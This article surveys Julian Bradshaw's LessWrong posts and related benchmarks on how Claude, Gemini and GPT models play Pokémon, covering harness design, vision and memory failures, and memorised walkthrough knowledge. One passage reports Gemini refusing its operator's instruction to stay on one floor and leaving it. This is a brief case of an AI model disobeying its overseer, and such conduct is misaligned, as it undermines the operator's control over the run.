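# Julian Bradshaw's Pokémon posts and the debate over games as evidence of AI agency

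## What the posts reported about how Claude plays

Claude Plays Pokémon is a live Twitch broadcast in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, plays the 1996 Game Boy game Pokémon Red. Viewers can read Claude's reasoning beside the game as it plays. Between March 2025 and mid-2026, Julian Bradshaw published a series of posts about the broadcast on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI and its risks. Readers there used them as evidence about whether such models can complete long tasks on their own. The posts are closer to field notes than to an experiment, since they come from a few people who watched one program play one game for a long time, wrote down where it went wrong, and argued about why.

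In Pokémon Red, the player guides a boy through towns, forests and caves, catching creatures and training them in turn-based battles. The player must win eight badges from the leaders of "gyms" before a last series of fights. Much of the game consists of errands that depend on one another. To cross Victory Road, the final cave, the player must push boulders onto switches, which requires a move named Strength. The man who gives out Strength wants his gold teeth returned first, and they lie on the ground in a park much earlier in the game. A player who walks past them has to work out later what is missing and go back.

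David Hershey, who helps Anthropic's customers build agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks without supervision), started the project as a sideline in mid-2024. He explained in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* (April 2025) that he wanted to see how Claude copes with working over a very long period. Programming a route for it would only have tested whether Claude follows instructions, which he already knew. He told The Information in February 2025 that Claude 3.0 Sonnet could not get the game going at all and that 3.5 Sonnet showed "glimmers of hope". That month Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and opened the stream to the public. The company's announcement, *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), included a chart showing that the new model won three badges while its predecessors stalled near the start. Even then, Hershey doubted that 3.7 Sonnet would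 finish the game.

The harness, the software that connects Claude to the game, sends it a screenshot along with some data from the game's memory, such as the current location. Claude writes a paragraph or more of reasoning and picks a button press. The harness carries it out and sends a new screenshot. Claude perceives nothing between screenshots, so, as Engadget described it, the model does not see the boy it controls walk or hear him bump into a tree. Claude's record of the game so far has to fit in its context window, the limited amount of text and images a model can take into account at once. When the window fills up, Claude condenses the contents into a summary and loses detail, Hershey told Ars Technica in an article excerpted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *AI can't beat Pokémon*. Claude must write anything it needs for longer into notes, which it saves and rereads.

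### Who wrote what

Bradshaw wrote the first post, *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, in March 2025 and included long quotes from a friend who had watched a lot of the stream. Two more posts followed in April. Bradshaw wrote *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* about a rival stream of a Google model. The friend, who asked to remain anonymous, wrote *Research Notes* about running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on the game at home, and Bradshaw edited it.

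*Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* appeared in December 2025, with an introduction by Bradshaw and notes by the friend. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* followed in May 2026, written mainly by the friend and heavily edited by Bradshaw. Bradshaw also posted short updates in between. The friend therefore contributed most of the close observation in the series and the best-known diagnosis, although people usually cite the posts under Bradshaw's name.

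### The diagnosis of March 2025

Bradshaw first judged that Claude played worse than a six-year-old would. Anthropic's chart, which he accepted as accurate, showed that Claude took about 35,000 steps (he wrote "actions") to earn three of the game's eight badges. Claude wrote paragraphs of reasoning for each step. On the stream, it had taken roughly 12,000 steps in 48 hours, or 250 an hour. At that pace, 35,000 steps would take 140 hours. He gave 26 hours for a human playthrough of the whole game, a figure from HowLongToBeat, a website where players log how long games took them.

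The public runs, each a fresh attempt at the game, went no better. The first was little more than a test. On the second, Claude needed 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels between the first and second badges. That run ended at 35,000 steps with two badges, because Claude never worked out that it had to talk to a character named Bill. It walked in circles, re-entered the same buildings and complained that the game might be broken. On the third run, it was back in Mt. Moon, where it tried to talk to opponents it had already beaten, searched solid walls for exits, and kept taking a short dead end instead of the longer correct path. Commenters reported that it got out after 68 or 69 hours.

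The friend based most of the argument on one episode from the third run. By then Claude had a better memory system, with short-term and long-term files that it could edit and archive, and the friend agreed that this helped it find its way. Then Claude lost a battle in Mt. Moon and, as happens after any defeat in the game, was moved back to the last Pokémon Center, which was outside the cave. Claude concluded that it had made it through Mt. Moon and deleted its notes on the route.

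The friend wrote that no memory system would save a player who does that. He called the missing ability executive function, meaning setting goals, ranking them, keeping several in view, and changing them when they fail. As further evidence, he wrote that Claude could train its creatures or move forward when either was its current goal, but it could hardly do both at once, and it did not turn back to train when its team was too weak to go on. He guessed that Claude would have been ten times further along with some human guidance once an hour. Nobody tested this, but the guess fits with what Bradshaw saw in battles, where Claude reasoned quite well over a short span.

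The friend also claimed, wrongly, that a program pressing random buttons had beaten the game. Commenters objected that the game has far too many bottlenecks for that, and traps that are practically impossible to escape. Bradshaw added a footnote saying that nobody had done it, and that the couple of "random" runs that finished had involved human direction. He kept the weaker claim that Claude would do better with more exploration and fewer carefully reasoned, short-sighted moves.

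### Sight, memory or executive function

A commenter on the March post thought it would be cleaner to separate Claude's weaknesses into vision, memory and executive function, which the post tended to bundle together. They guessed that Claude's executive function might even be at human level, but that its memory, especially visual memory, was worse than a six-year-old's.

The same footage fits all of these readings. If Claude walks past the ladder that leads out of a cave, it may not recognise a ladder in a few grey pixels. It may have recognised the ladder an hour ago and lost it in a summary, or it may have the ladder in view and in its notes and still go somewhere else. Another viewer saw a failure of this last kind when Claude recorded that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through an eastern wall, then tried the wall again each time it came into sight. The deleted notes are just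 as ambiguous. Claude may have misread where it was, lost track of the defeat that put it there, or closed a goal without checking.

Observers sometimes disagreed about whether Claude was failing. On the third run, Claude began letting all its Pokémon faint on purpose, which Engadget presented as one of its more novel solutions, a way to escape from Mt. Moon. A commenter under *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* gave a less flattering account. Claude knew that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City, the next town, and Route 4 runs on both sides of the cave. It therefore searched for a nonexistent way around the cave, and whenever it went inside and made progress toward the real exit, it let its team faint to get back to the entrance. It stopped only after a second copy of Claude, which the harness ran as a critic, pointed out the loop.

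In *Research Notes*, the friend tried to separate the causes by changing the software and watching what improved. Vision now ranked first, unlike in the March ranking. In the opening bedroom, all three models usually headed straight for the bed or a potted plant, said the stairs were there, and then wandered for 50 to 70 steps or more until they found the real ones by chance. When the friend asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to draw a text map of a forest, it drew an almost solid block of trees. The Claude run being streamed at the time had stalled at a gym behind a tree that the player must cut down. The friend thought bad vision had almost certainly ended its progress, since Claude could not tell this tree from the ordinary ones.

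The friend rated memory as less serious than the other problems, because summaries and notes solved most of it. A subtler problem remained, which was that a model does not track how long things take. When it solves a puzzle that held it up for two days, it does not register the delay and fails to write the solution down.

The friend also said the models had a poor "grasp on reality", meaning that they could not tell what was certainly true from what was nearly impossible. Claude once asserted that a different building was the Cerulean City gym and that the game's memory must be wrong. o3 got the position of three objects in a laboratory wrong by a couple of squares and stuck to its error for hundreds of steps, though the screen showed nothing where it thought they were. Poor vision might explain o3's error, but it can't fully explain Claude's, because Claude had received the gym's correct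 location as text.

### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7

For most of 2025, new Claude models got no further in the story than 3.7 Sonnet had. Bradshaw noted in *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* that Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 only reached the same sticking point faster. Opus 4.5 was the first to get past it. It recognised doors, shops and gyms as soon as they appeared, noticed sooner when it was repeating itself, and could repeat a task if it had written down how to do it. It took about 1,000 steps to get through Mt. Moon, whereas the 78 hours of the second run would come to nearly 20,000 steps at the pace Bradshaw had estimated in March.

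Claude still got stuck in ways that were clearly not human. To enter the gym of Erika, the fourth leader, the player again has to cut down a tree. Claude knew that cutting was involved, but it spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, circling the top of the building and trying to cut through the roof. It then gave up and played another part of the game. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost at once.

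Claude would walk right past the tree while searching for an open path, then notice it minutes later on the way back, when it was no longer searching. The friend compared this to the inattentional blindness of people who miss a man in a gorilla suit because they are busy watching a basketball game. He warned readers not to take words like "ignoring" literally, and supposed that the model's attention mechanism screens out what it scores as irrelevant. This is a conjecture from behaviour, since nobody looked inside the model. If he is right, what Claude sees depends on what it is trying to do, which makes seeing and planning harder to separate. Claude also made the opposite mistake near a goal, when it "saw" the thing it wanted. After hours of looking for an elevator, it mistook a grey wall for one.

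The friend compared Opus 4.5's memory to that of a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories and keeps track of life by constantly writing notes. Opus 4.5 could refer back to roughly the last fifteen minutes in its context window. Beyond that it had only its notes, and it could not check them against any memory of the events. A good note let it perform like a human player, but one wrong assumption in a note could wreck progress for days. The comparison also accounts for Claude's odd patience, since a player who can't remember the last thousand laps does not get bored with them. A commenter in March had described a related difference between Claude and a child. Walking and using menus soon become automatic for a child, so the one spot where things keep going wrong stands out, whereas Claude works through every move afresh.

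*A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* describes the rest of the Opus 4.5 run, mostly its time in Silph Co. and the Safari Zone. In Silph Co., an office tower, the player needs a key card that lies on the ground. Claude was convinced that items on the ground were worthless, and it often mistook the card for a person, although the harness labelled such objects in text. It spent just over 50,000 steps there, compared with 29,000 for everything before, and then picked up the card for no reason viewers could see. The Safari Zone, the park with the gold teeth, went much better. Hershey had predicted in 2025 that it would be a serious obstacle because the player may take only a limited number of paces inside. Claude searched it in about 8,000 steps, left without Strength, and later used its notes to go straight back for it.

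Claude then reached the Cinnabar Mansion, where switches open some barriers and close others. It could not work out which switches controlled which barriers, wrote its mistakes into its notes, and needed 112,000 steps over several months to get through. At Victory Road, it could not make out the floor switches for the boulders. Two weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and the stream started over, ending the run there.

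Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, compared with around 200,000 for Opus 4.5. Each model had a single run, and a lucky find like the key card can save tens of thousands of steps, so the ratio is unreliable, but Opus 4.6 does seem to have been faster. It also got stuck at the boulder puzzles. It solved the first by pushing the boulder onto every square it could reach, but this method became hopeless as the rooms grew, and it stayed in the cave for months. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. The friend attributed this to an accumulation of small gains rather than a leap in intelligence. He thought the decisive gain was that Opus 4.7 could see the switches, even without the zoom tool that Hershey had just added to the harness. Even so, it took nearly a day on one puzzle to work out that it should keep pushing a boulder left, toward a switch already in its notes.

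Some viewers disagreed about whether Claude could see the switches. One commenter on the May post recalled that Opus 4.6, and perhaps Opus 4.5, noticed that the switch was an unusual tile and speculated about what it was, but then dismissed it as an item or floor decoration. At one point Opus 4.6 wrote down what a switch looks like, which helped it with later puzzles until it deleted the note while cleaning up its memory. The model seldom tried to find the odd tile before pushing the boulder. The commenter thought the failure was mainly one of reasoning and strategy, with some weakness in visual memory. If the recollection is right, it is too strong to say that the model "could not see the switch", because its own text mentioned the tile. Better vision may still have helped Opus 4.7 by making the tile harder to dismiss.

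The winning run also had some luck, because Opus 4.7 never taught its team Dig, a move that lets the player leave a cave at once and so resets the puzzles inside. Dig had badly set back earlier Claudes. In spring 2025 the model went into Mt. Moon, got stuck and dug its way back to the start more than a hundred times. Other commenters pointed out that Opus 4.7 could send longer strings of button presses in one step, which makes its step count hard to compare with earlier ones. One of them suspected that it had pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to cover the same ground. The same commenter thought its readiness to give up and try something else helped inside a puzzle but also led it to walk out of dungeons it could solve.

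### Worse than a six-year-old?

In March 2025, commenters argued about the comparison with a child more than any other claim. One had played Pokémon Red at eight or nine and got stuck in the first room, as Claude 3.0 Sonnet had, where the player has to stand on a carpet and press down to leave. Other people had told similar stories online. One had mistaken a forest exit for a wall, and another had lost a battle near Mt. Moon, thought the game was over, and deleted the save. Adults who don't play video games also get stuck in tutorials. The commenter argued that people get unstuck by asking someone or searching the internet, and that Claude could do neither.

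The 26-hour figure drew separate criticism because it comes from people who finished the game and then chose to record their time on a website for enthusiasts. One critic doubted that even half of those who have played a Pokémon game ever finished it.

Bradshaw conceded that the figure leans toward practised players, but said it was the most objective one he could find and matched his memory of beating the game as a child. He also thought committed players were a fair comparison, because Claude never quits and knows a lot about Pokémon from its training. On getting stuck, he said a six-year-old who kept at it as long as Claude did would do much better, because a child tries new things and learns from mistakes. His critic answered that even a sample of committed players leaves out those who tried hard and failed.

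Bradshaw's claim about speed survives the objection. Even if the 26 hours were tripled, a human would finish the whole game in little more than half the time Claude took to earn three badges. The claim about six-year-olds is weaker because both sides relied on memories, and the first objector later said they would have had little complaint about "worse than a 9 year old". The question came up again in May 2026 in the comments on *On getting unstuck*, a post about what people might learn from Claude's long struggle. One commenter was sceptical of the whole idea, arguing that some unusual deficiency makes Claude worse at this kind of problem than most small children. In 2025 one reader had suggested testing the comparison by streaming a six-year-old playing the game without outside help. Nobody in the discussion reported having done so.

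## How the harness changes the result

Claude and Gemini had much more to work with in 2025 than the screen and eight buttons a child gets when playing Pokémon Red. Their harnesses read facts from the game's memory, drew markings on the screenshots, condensed the history and ran extra copies of the model to give advice. Each aid made up for something the model did badly, so a result depends on both the model and the harness, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

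### What a harness supplies

In 2025 the models could not reliably tell floor from wall in a bare screenshot, so developers laid a grid of coordinates over it and coloured the squares. On the Claude stream, red marked squares that block the player and cyan marked open ones. In *Research Notes*, Bradshaw's friend called this overlay perhaps the biggest "dirty secret" of the runs, since without it the models spent much of their time trying to walk through walls. Even with it, they sometimes walked straight at a red square.

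The line of text naming the current location mattered more than the friend had expected. Without it, the models made up a location and acted on it, and even with it they often reasoned that the line must be wrong. They stopped doubting it only after he warned them in the prompt that the location came straight from the game's memory and that they must trust it absolutely.

Many harnesses also have a pathfinding tool, which works out the route to a given destination. This compensates for weak spatial reasoning. The friend found all three models he tried hopeless at any route more complicated than a straight line, even after he labelled the grid and explained the coordinates.

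Harnesses use summaries and notes as a substitute for memory. Gemini's harness replaced older messages with a summary about every 100 steps, according to the project's About page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). The stated reason was to reduce input, but a shorter history may also lead to better decisions. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) quotes Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, which found that once the context grew well past 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model tended to repeat actions from its long history instead of making new plans.

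Google's report, which *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reprints in part, describes a critic that ran every 25 turns. It read the same context as the main Gemini, tried to point out hallucinations, and suggested what to do next based on what Gemini remembered about the game. A critic is useful when the player doesn't detect that it is stuck in a loop. The friend's critic broke some of these loops, but it occasionally repeated a false belief from the main conversation as advice.

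### Gemini and Claude in April 2025

That spring, Google promoted Gemini 2.5 Pro's progress on Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Red. Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in about 68,000 steps compared with Claude's 215,000. In *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Bradshaw concluded that nobody could tell from this which model played better. Even leaving the harnesses aside, the step counts are misleading, because Claude made its last real advance at about 118,000 steps and was stuck for nearly half of its total.

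Both harnesses had the parts described above, but Gemini received fuller text labels and a text minimap, which filled in as it explored and so gave it a record of where it had been. Bradshaw considered this a significant advantage for a model that reads the screen poorly. A commenter on *Research Notes* added that Gemini's harness read the game's memory to find the trees that the player can cut, and labelled them. The friend had suggested that Gemini might be ahead only because it could see a tree that Claude couldn't. If the commenter is right, Gemini didn't need to see the tree, because the harness labelled it.

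The two pathfinding tools caused more disagreement. Claude picked a square on the screen, and ordinary code walked the character there. Gemini called on another copy of itself, which had to simulate a search algorithm by reasoning alone, checking every square one move away, then every square two moves away, and so on until it found the destination. Bradshaw thought Claude's tool was "arguably" the better one. A commenter disagreed strongly, because Claude's tool could only reach squares already on the screen, so Claude still had to work out how to get around a long wall, while Gemini could ask for a route to a point halfway across the map. Gemini was not allowed to use its pathfinder to enter unexplored squares, but on a return visit it could probably cross in a turn or two a maze that would take Claude all day. It was also less likely to forget on the way why it had gone in. This objection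 strengthens Bradshaw's conclusion, because it means even more of Gemini's lead could have come from the harness.

The harness also changed during the run. Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google who ran the Gemini stream, added the pathfinder on 14 April, and Gemini used it to solve a maze in the Team Rocket Hideout. Zhang wrote that he made general improvements and gave no specific hints, except to tell Gemini that, because of a bug in the game, it had to talk to one character twice to get a key. Bradshaw reported another intervention that looks fairly specific, in which Zhang told Gemini to stay on one floor of the hideout and solve the maze there. Gemini refused and left the floor.

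Zhang asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark, and he never claimed that Gemini had won. When someone on Reddit asked why Gemini had been more successful, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion."

One commenter called Bradshaw's post a straw man, arguing that nobody had claimed the test was rigorous and that getting so far with a fairly light harness was an achievement in itself. Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google's AI Studio, had qualified Google's claim by mentioning "a different agent harness" when he announced the lead. So Bradshaw was refuting an inference that readers might draw more than anything Google said outright. He estimated that a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs and perhaps a year, by which time there would be new models to test.

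### Three models on nearly the same harness

The friend came closer to a fair comparison by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 at home. He started with a basic version of Hershey's Claude harness and added aids one at a time. He kept rewriting the prompt, so this wasn't a controlled experiment.

He first restored the coordinate grid, because Claude could not use the navigation tool without knowing which square was which. Next he let the models attach permanent labels to places on the map, such as where a door led. This helped immediately, but only a little. Claude no longer forgot a Pokémon Center it had seen, but it needed strong prompting to write labels at all, and a wrong label could distract it for hundreds of steps.

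He then coloured the squares the model had already visited, hoping to steer it toward unvisited ones. The colours had little effect until he told Claude to use them for a "depth-first search", which means following one branch to its end before trying another. Claude made a decent attempt at this in a forest maze but lost confidence just short of the exit. Asking the models to draw their own text maps probably did more harm than good. He concluded that the red and cyan overlay was necessary and that the critic helped more often than it hurt.

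This cost about $30 per 2,000 steps, typically enough to choose a first Pokémon and reach the next town. o3 once used 800 steps and around $100 on something it had misidentified as a Pokémon Center. Because of the cost, the friend experimented with the early game instead of letting any model run to the end, so his trial provides little evidence about the later obstacles.

Even here, the harness could not be quite identical for all three models. Gemini noticed the screenshot consistently only when all the text came before it in a single block. o3 often overlooked information in a tool's output, so the friend moved it into a separate message. The models also had different strengths. o3 played some of the best openings he had seen but would not give up a mistaken belief. Claude was the quickest to admit it had been talking nonsense but had the worst vision. Gemini's vision was somewhat better,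 but the friend was not convinced this made it a meaningfully better player.

### The completed runs

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, and other models followed. Most of the figures below come from Bradshaw's posts and updates. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* gives the step counts for o3 and GPT-5, and *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5's harness.

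| Model | Game | Harness | Steps | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | Heavy: minimap, labelled squares, pathfinder, boulder-puzzle helper; changed during the run | about 106,500 | about 815 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | Heavy: the tools from the first run, in place from the start | 36,801 | 406 |
| o3 | Red | Heavy, custom-built | 18,184 | about 388 |
| GPT-5 | Red | Location, team and tile data; notepad; minimap built by the model | 6,470 | — |
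| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | Fairly minimal | 9,454 | 108 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Light: marked squares, notes, zoom tool | — | 325 |
| GPT-5.5 | FireRed | Heavy | — | about 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Vision-only | — | just over 50 |

The table is not a straightforward ranking, because the games differ. Crystal is longer and more complex than Red. FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, takes an average player about 30 hours instead of 26, but it removes some awkward features of the original, such as the tiny inventory. Step counts are also hard to compare. As Karten and colleagues point out, the projects report "steps", "actions" and "turns" without a shared definition, and the number of button presses in a step varies. Hours depend partly on how fast a company's servers respond.

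Each row also covers only one run. Gemini's second attempt took about a third as many steps as its first, but it used a newer version of the model and a finished harness, so the improvement has at least two possible causes. Nobody has run all the models through a whole game on one harness. Bradshaw explained in December 2025 that this would take too much time and money, and that the developers of the three main streams each had free access to only one company's models.

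### Lighter harnesses in 2026

The Claude harness also changed in both directions. Before Opus 4.7's winning run, Hershey added the zoom tool and another that let Claude save all or part of a screenshot as a visual reference. In Cerulean City, Claude mistook the Pokémon Center for a shop because of its blue roof, then worked out the mistake when it saw the real shop and checked its saved picture. The friend did not think either tool decided the run. One commenter thought a smaller change mattered more. It let Claude press the A button several times in one step during menus and dialogue, so running away from random battles in Victory Road took fewer steps and left more room in the context window for the puzzles.

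Over the same year, Hershey removed the critic, hints about how to read the graphics, and much of the general advice in the prompt. He also removed limits on notes and button presses that were meant to prevent mistakes. Opus 4.7 therefore won with some new aids but without some that earlier models had. Nobody has reported running the older models on the new harness, so the net effect of all the changes is unknown.

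Zhang also stripped down the Gemini harness after people criticised its complexity. Around March 2026, about two months before Claude's win, Gemini finished Blue without the minimap, the ready-made pathfinding and boulder-puzzle helpers, or the data on which squares were open. The friend considered this harness comparable to Claude's, although Gemini could still write Python programs to find its way. Gemini therefore finished first on roughly equal terms, but with a much newer model than the one in the 2025 comparison.

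The largest reduction in the harness came in June 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten FireRed from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra game data. It said earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with more helpful harnesses. If that is right, Fable 5 could do for itself what the overlay, the location line and the pathfinder had done for its predecessors. Fable 5 finished about an hour faster than GPT-5.5 did with an extensive harness.

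The evidence for Fable 5's run is thinner than for the streams. Viewers could watch Opus 4.7 fail for days, but they could not check Fable 5's run in the same way. Bradshaw noted that Anthropic had released only two short, edited videos and had quickly taken one down. The company also gave no step count, cost or number of attempts, and did not explain how the harness carried information beyond the context window.

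### Does the help count?

Bradshaw argued in 2025 that too much scaffolding leaves people "hardly even testing the models, just the harnesses". For Pokémon to be a good benchmark, he wrote, models need to manage it mostly on their own. *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*, a blog post by a developer who tried to reproduce the Fable 5 run, also argues that testing with a thick harness measures the engineer and the model combined. Of the nine code repositories the developer compared, only one gave the model only screenshots, and it stopped after 100 turns because it had no memory.

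Others thought the help was part of the achievement. After Gemini's first win, a commenter argued that the added tools were not cheating in any practical sense, because companies that use AI also have developers who notice where it fails and add special handling. Zhang argued that the minimap compensates for a gap in current models, since people build a map in their heads as they play and the models can't do this on their own. Bradshaw had moved partway toward this side by December 2025, when he wrote that better harnesses were a real source of progress and perhaps a more effective one at the time than raw intelligence.

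Specifying what the result is supposed to predict would resolve much of this dispute. A company that wants a known task done can pay engineers to clear the obstacles, so the right test for that purpose measures the model and harness together. The same result is much weaker evidence of how a model would handle an obstacle that no engineer had foreseen. It also matters how specific the help is. Summaries and a critic would be useful in almost any long task, whereas Gemini's boulder-puzzle helper was for one kind of puzzle in one game.

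To keep his help fair, the friend tried to supply only what the models clearly were not built for, such as long-term memory and good vision, and to leave the reasoning and decisions to them. His labelling tool shows how hard this is. It was meant as a memory aid, but Claude did not realise when a label was worth writing and needed instructions in the prompt. Deciding what is worth remembering is a matter of judgement, and he asked his readers whether giving this help was fair.

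### Separating the model from the harness

*The PokeAgent Challenge*, published in March 2026, was an attempt to measure the effects of the model and the harness separately. Karten and colleagues describe each system by what it shows the model, what tools it offers, how it stores memories, how it gives feedback, and whether anyone has trained the model for the task. Their shorter task is to reach and beat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald, and it is divided into 15 milestones. The game keeps running while the model thinks, so slow reasoning uses up time.

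Five leading models were tested on the same harness. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes for an average human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached every milestone, but its runs took about 6 to 21 hours. GPT-5.2 fell between the two. The model therefore makes a large difference when the harness stays the same, although measuring real time rewards quick answers as well as good ones. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, needed more actions than the larger Gemini 3 Pro but finished sooner.

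Changing the harness made at least as much difference. Without one, leading models completed effectively 0% of the task. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in dialogue. General-purpose coding harnesses such as Claude Code did better but lost track of where they were in the game. In the public competition that accompanied the research, a team called Deepest finished in 2 hours 4 minutes with Gemini 2.5 Flash. That beat the organisers' best average, even though the model was older than any Gemini in their trial. Deepest's harness included a guidebook with advice for each milestone, so some of that speed came from human knowledge of the game. The winning team finished in 40 minutes. It had a language model write scripts for each part of the route, then trained small neural networks to improve on them.

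One part of the paper's analysis is doubtful. The paper describes its own harness as having a critic, and the Claude and Gemini streams, as of mid-2025, as having no explicit way to evaluate their own decisions. But both streams had critics in April 2025, and the Gemini stream's About page still described one in June.

The 0% figure should also be read with caution, because a very small amount of help can improve results a lot. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 models on a longer stretch of Emerald, up to the third gym. The minimal harness had no notes, pathfinder or critic, but it included a text map of the squares around the player, and the game advanced by a fixed amount at each step instead of running in real time. Under these conditions, the Pro model typically reached 98% of the milestones. The paper also compares two generations of Gemini on Crystal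 with the harness held constant. Gemini 3 Pro reached the early milestones in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which at one point spent 16,403 turns in and around a lighthouse because it kept acting on bad assumptions.

A newer benchmark, *SpeedrunBench* (2026), extends the comparison of models to October 2026, but covers only the start of Pokémon Blue. Opus 5 won the first badge in 160,021 frames of game time, GPT-5.6 Sol in 283,474 and Grok 4.6 in 477,140, while Kimi K3 did not win it. The human record is about 40,000 frames, or 11 minutes at 60 frames a second. A test that recorded only whether a model won the badge would give the three successful models the same score.

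A commenter on Bradshaw's April 2025 post had proposed another way around the problem, which was to let the model build its own harness. Zhang moved in this direction later that year by giving Gemini general tools for writing programs and setting up its own helpers. This led to new kinds of failure. In August 2025, Gemini was stuck for 1,003 turns after it deleted a working menu tool, wrote a replacement that it called in the wrong format, and left itself a note to trust the new tool.

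In *Continual Harness*, Karten and colleagues automated the process. At regular intervals, the model reviewed its recent play and rewrote its own prompt, notes, tools and helpers without restarting the game. With this setup, Gemini 3 Pro reached every milestone in Emerald at a typical cost of $130. With the minimal harness, it reached 98% of them at a typical cost of $215. The much weaker Flash-Lite model reached 20% of the milestones with the minimal harness and fewer when it had to maintain its own harness.

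## Whether skill at Pokémon carries over to other tasks

Readers cared about Claude's trouble in Mt. Moon because they thought it suggested how Claude would handle other long tasks. As far as anyone knew, Anthropic had not trained Claude to play Pokémon, so Claude had to rely on abilities it would also use elsewhere, such as planning, keeping records and recovering from mistakes. A commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* called this a test of "pure transfer learning", meaning the use of skills from one kind of task on another.

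A model's success or failure at Pokémon can be a poor guide to its skill at other tasks. It might win because it already knows the game or has practised on similar ones, or lose because it can't make out a few grey pixels, which would matter little for writing software. Hershey told Engadget that Claude might need only a few small skills to beat the game, and that the benchmark would then not be very interesting.

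### What the models already knew

In May 2026, Bradshaw's friend conceded that every language model had clearly been trained on the walkthroughs. Later versions of Claude had learned roughly where the dungeon exits were, where to find moves such as Strength, how the plot unfolds, and which floor of Silph Co. holds the key. The friend now thought Gemini's first run had got further than Claude because Gemini had memorized the way out of Cerulean City, which leads past a tree on the east side. People had already credited that lead to Gemini's better vision and to a harness that labelled the trees, and there is no way to tell from the runs which explanation is right.

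He still thought that the models' own ability contributed most, because they had little or no information about how to solve individual puzzles. The long delays support his view, since Opus 4.5 had information about the plot but still spent months in the Cinnabar Mansion.

Memorised knowledge could also do harm. According to a commenter, Hershey said it often hurt Claude more than it helped, and his prompt told Claude to rely on its notes instead. Claude's search for a way around Mt. Moon started from a true fact about Route 4. The mix-up over the Pokémon Center in Cerulean City, which every model makes at first, comes from later Pokémon games, where blue roofs do mark shops.

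### The FireRed replication

In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the developer Qingze Hu reports more direct evidence of memorised knowledge. Hu tried to reproduce Anthropic's vision-only FireRed run with a harness of about 800 lines. At each step, Claude Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 steps, the model replaced the history with a summary. The game kept running while the model thought, and the prompt told the model not to rely on anything it remembered about Pokémon. Hu used a Chinese fan translation of the game because that was the copy at hand.

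Fable 5 won the first badge at step 1,785, at a cost of $65.40, and had reached the next route when the run ended at Hu's limit of 2,000 steps. Hu estimated that a full game would take tens of thousands of steps and cost a few thousand dollars at most, if the notorious obstacles went as smoothly as the opening.

Hu then read the model's reasoning. At step 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the rival would pick Charmander and challenge it, and that it should then go north to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" at the shop and take it back to the professor. It did not receive the parcel until step 219. Hu cautioned that a model's account of its own thinking does not directly show what happens inside it. But the name of the parcel could not have come from the screen. The notes and reasoning also used the English names of towns that the screen showed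 only in Chinese.

The instruction to ignore this knowledge failed. Hu doubted that any wording would work, because a model that set aside everything it had learned couldn't recognise a dialogue box. But Fable 5 did learn some things during play. After walking into a ledge, it found the gap, noted that ledges can only be crossed downward, and had no more trouble with them.

Hu also tried the same model and harness on Pokémon Crystal, again in Chinese. Over 763 steps and three fresh starts, Fable 5 never got across Route 29, near the start of the game. Its method looked sensible, since it worked out that the ledges were one-way, tested the gaps and recorded what failed. But it knew the coming errands only in outline, whereas it had known FireRed's almost line by line. Hu concluded that the model's fluency depended on how detailed its memory of the game was, and that vision did not explain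 the difference.

That conclusion goes beyond what one run per game can show. One run is enough to prove that something is possible, so Hu did establish that Fable 5 can win a badge from screenshots and that it brings walkthrough knowledge with it. But one run per game can't give a typical speed, as Hu acknowledged, or explain why the games went differently. Hu ruled out vision because the same model was reading Chinese in both, but a gap in a ledge doesn't look the same in the two games. Crystal was made for the Game Boy Color, and FireRed for the Game Boy Advance, a later console with a larger screen and more colours. The Crystal session also had interruptions and ended when the money ran out.

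In August 2026, Fable 5 got through the opening of a third game, Pokémon Sapphire, faster than FireRed's. Hu reported in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* that the model remembered Sapphire's region as completely as FireRed's. Sapphire, like FireRed, is a Game Boy Advance game, so either better memory or clearer graphics would explain the result.

It is hard to find a Pokémon game that is entirely new to a model. For *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu chose a fan-made game from January 2026 that is essentially absent from the training data. But the player's base in that game is a building from FireRed, and one long chapter takes place in Kanto, the setting of Red and FireRed.

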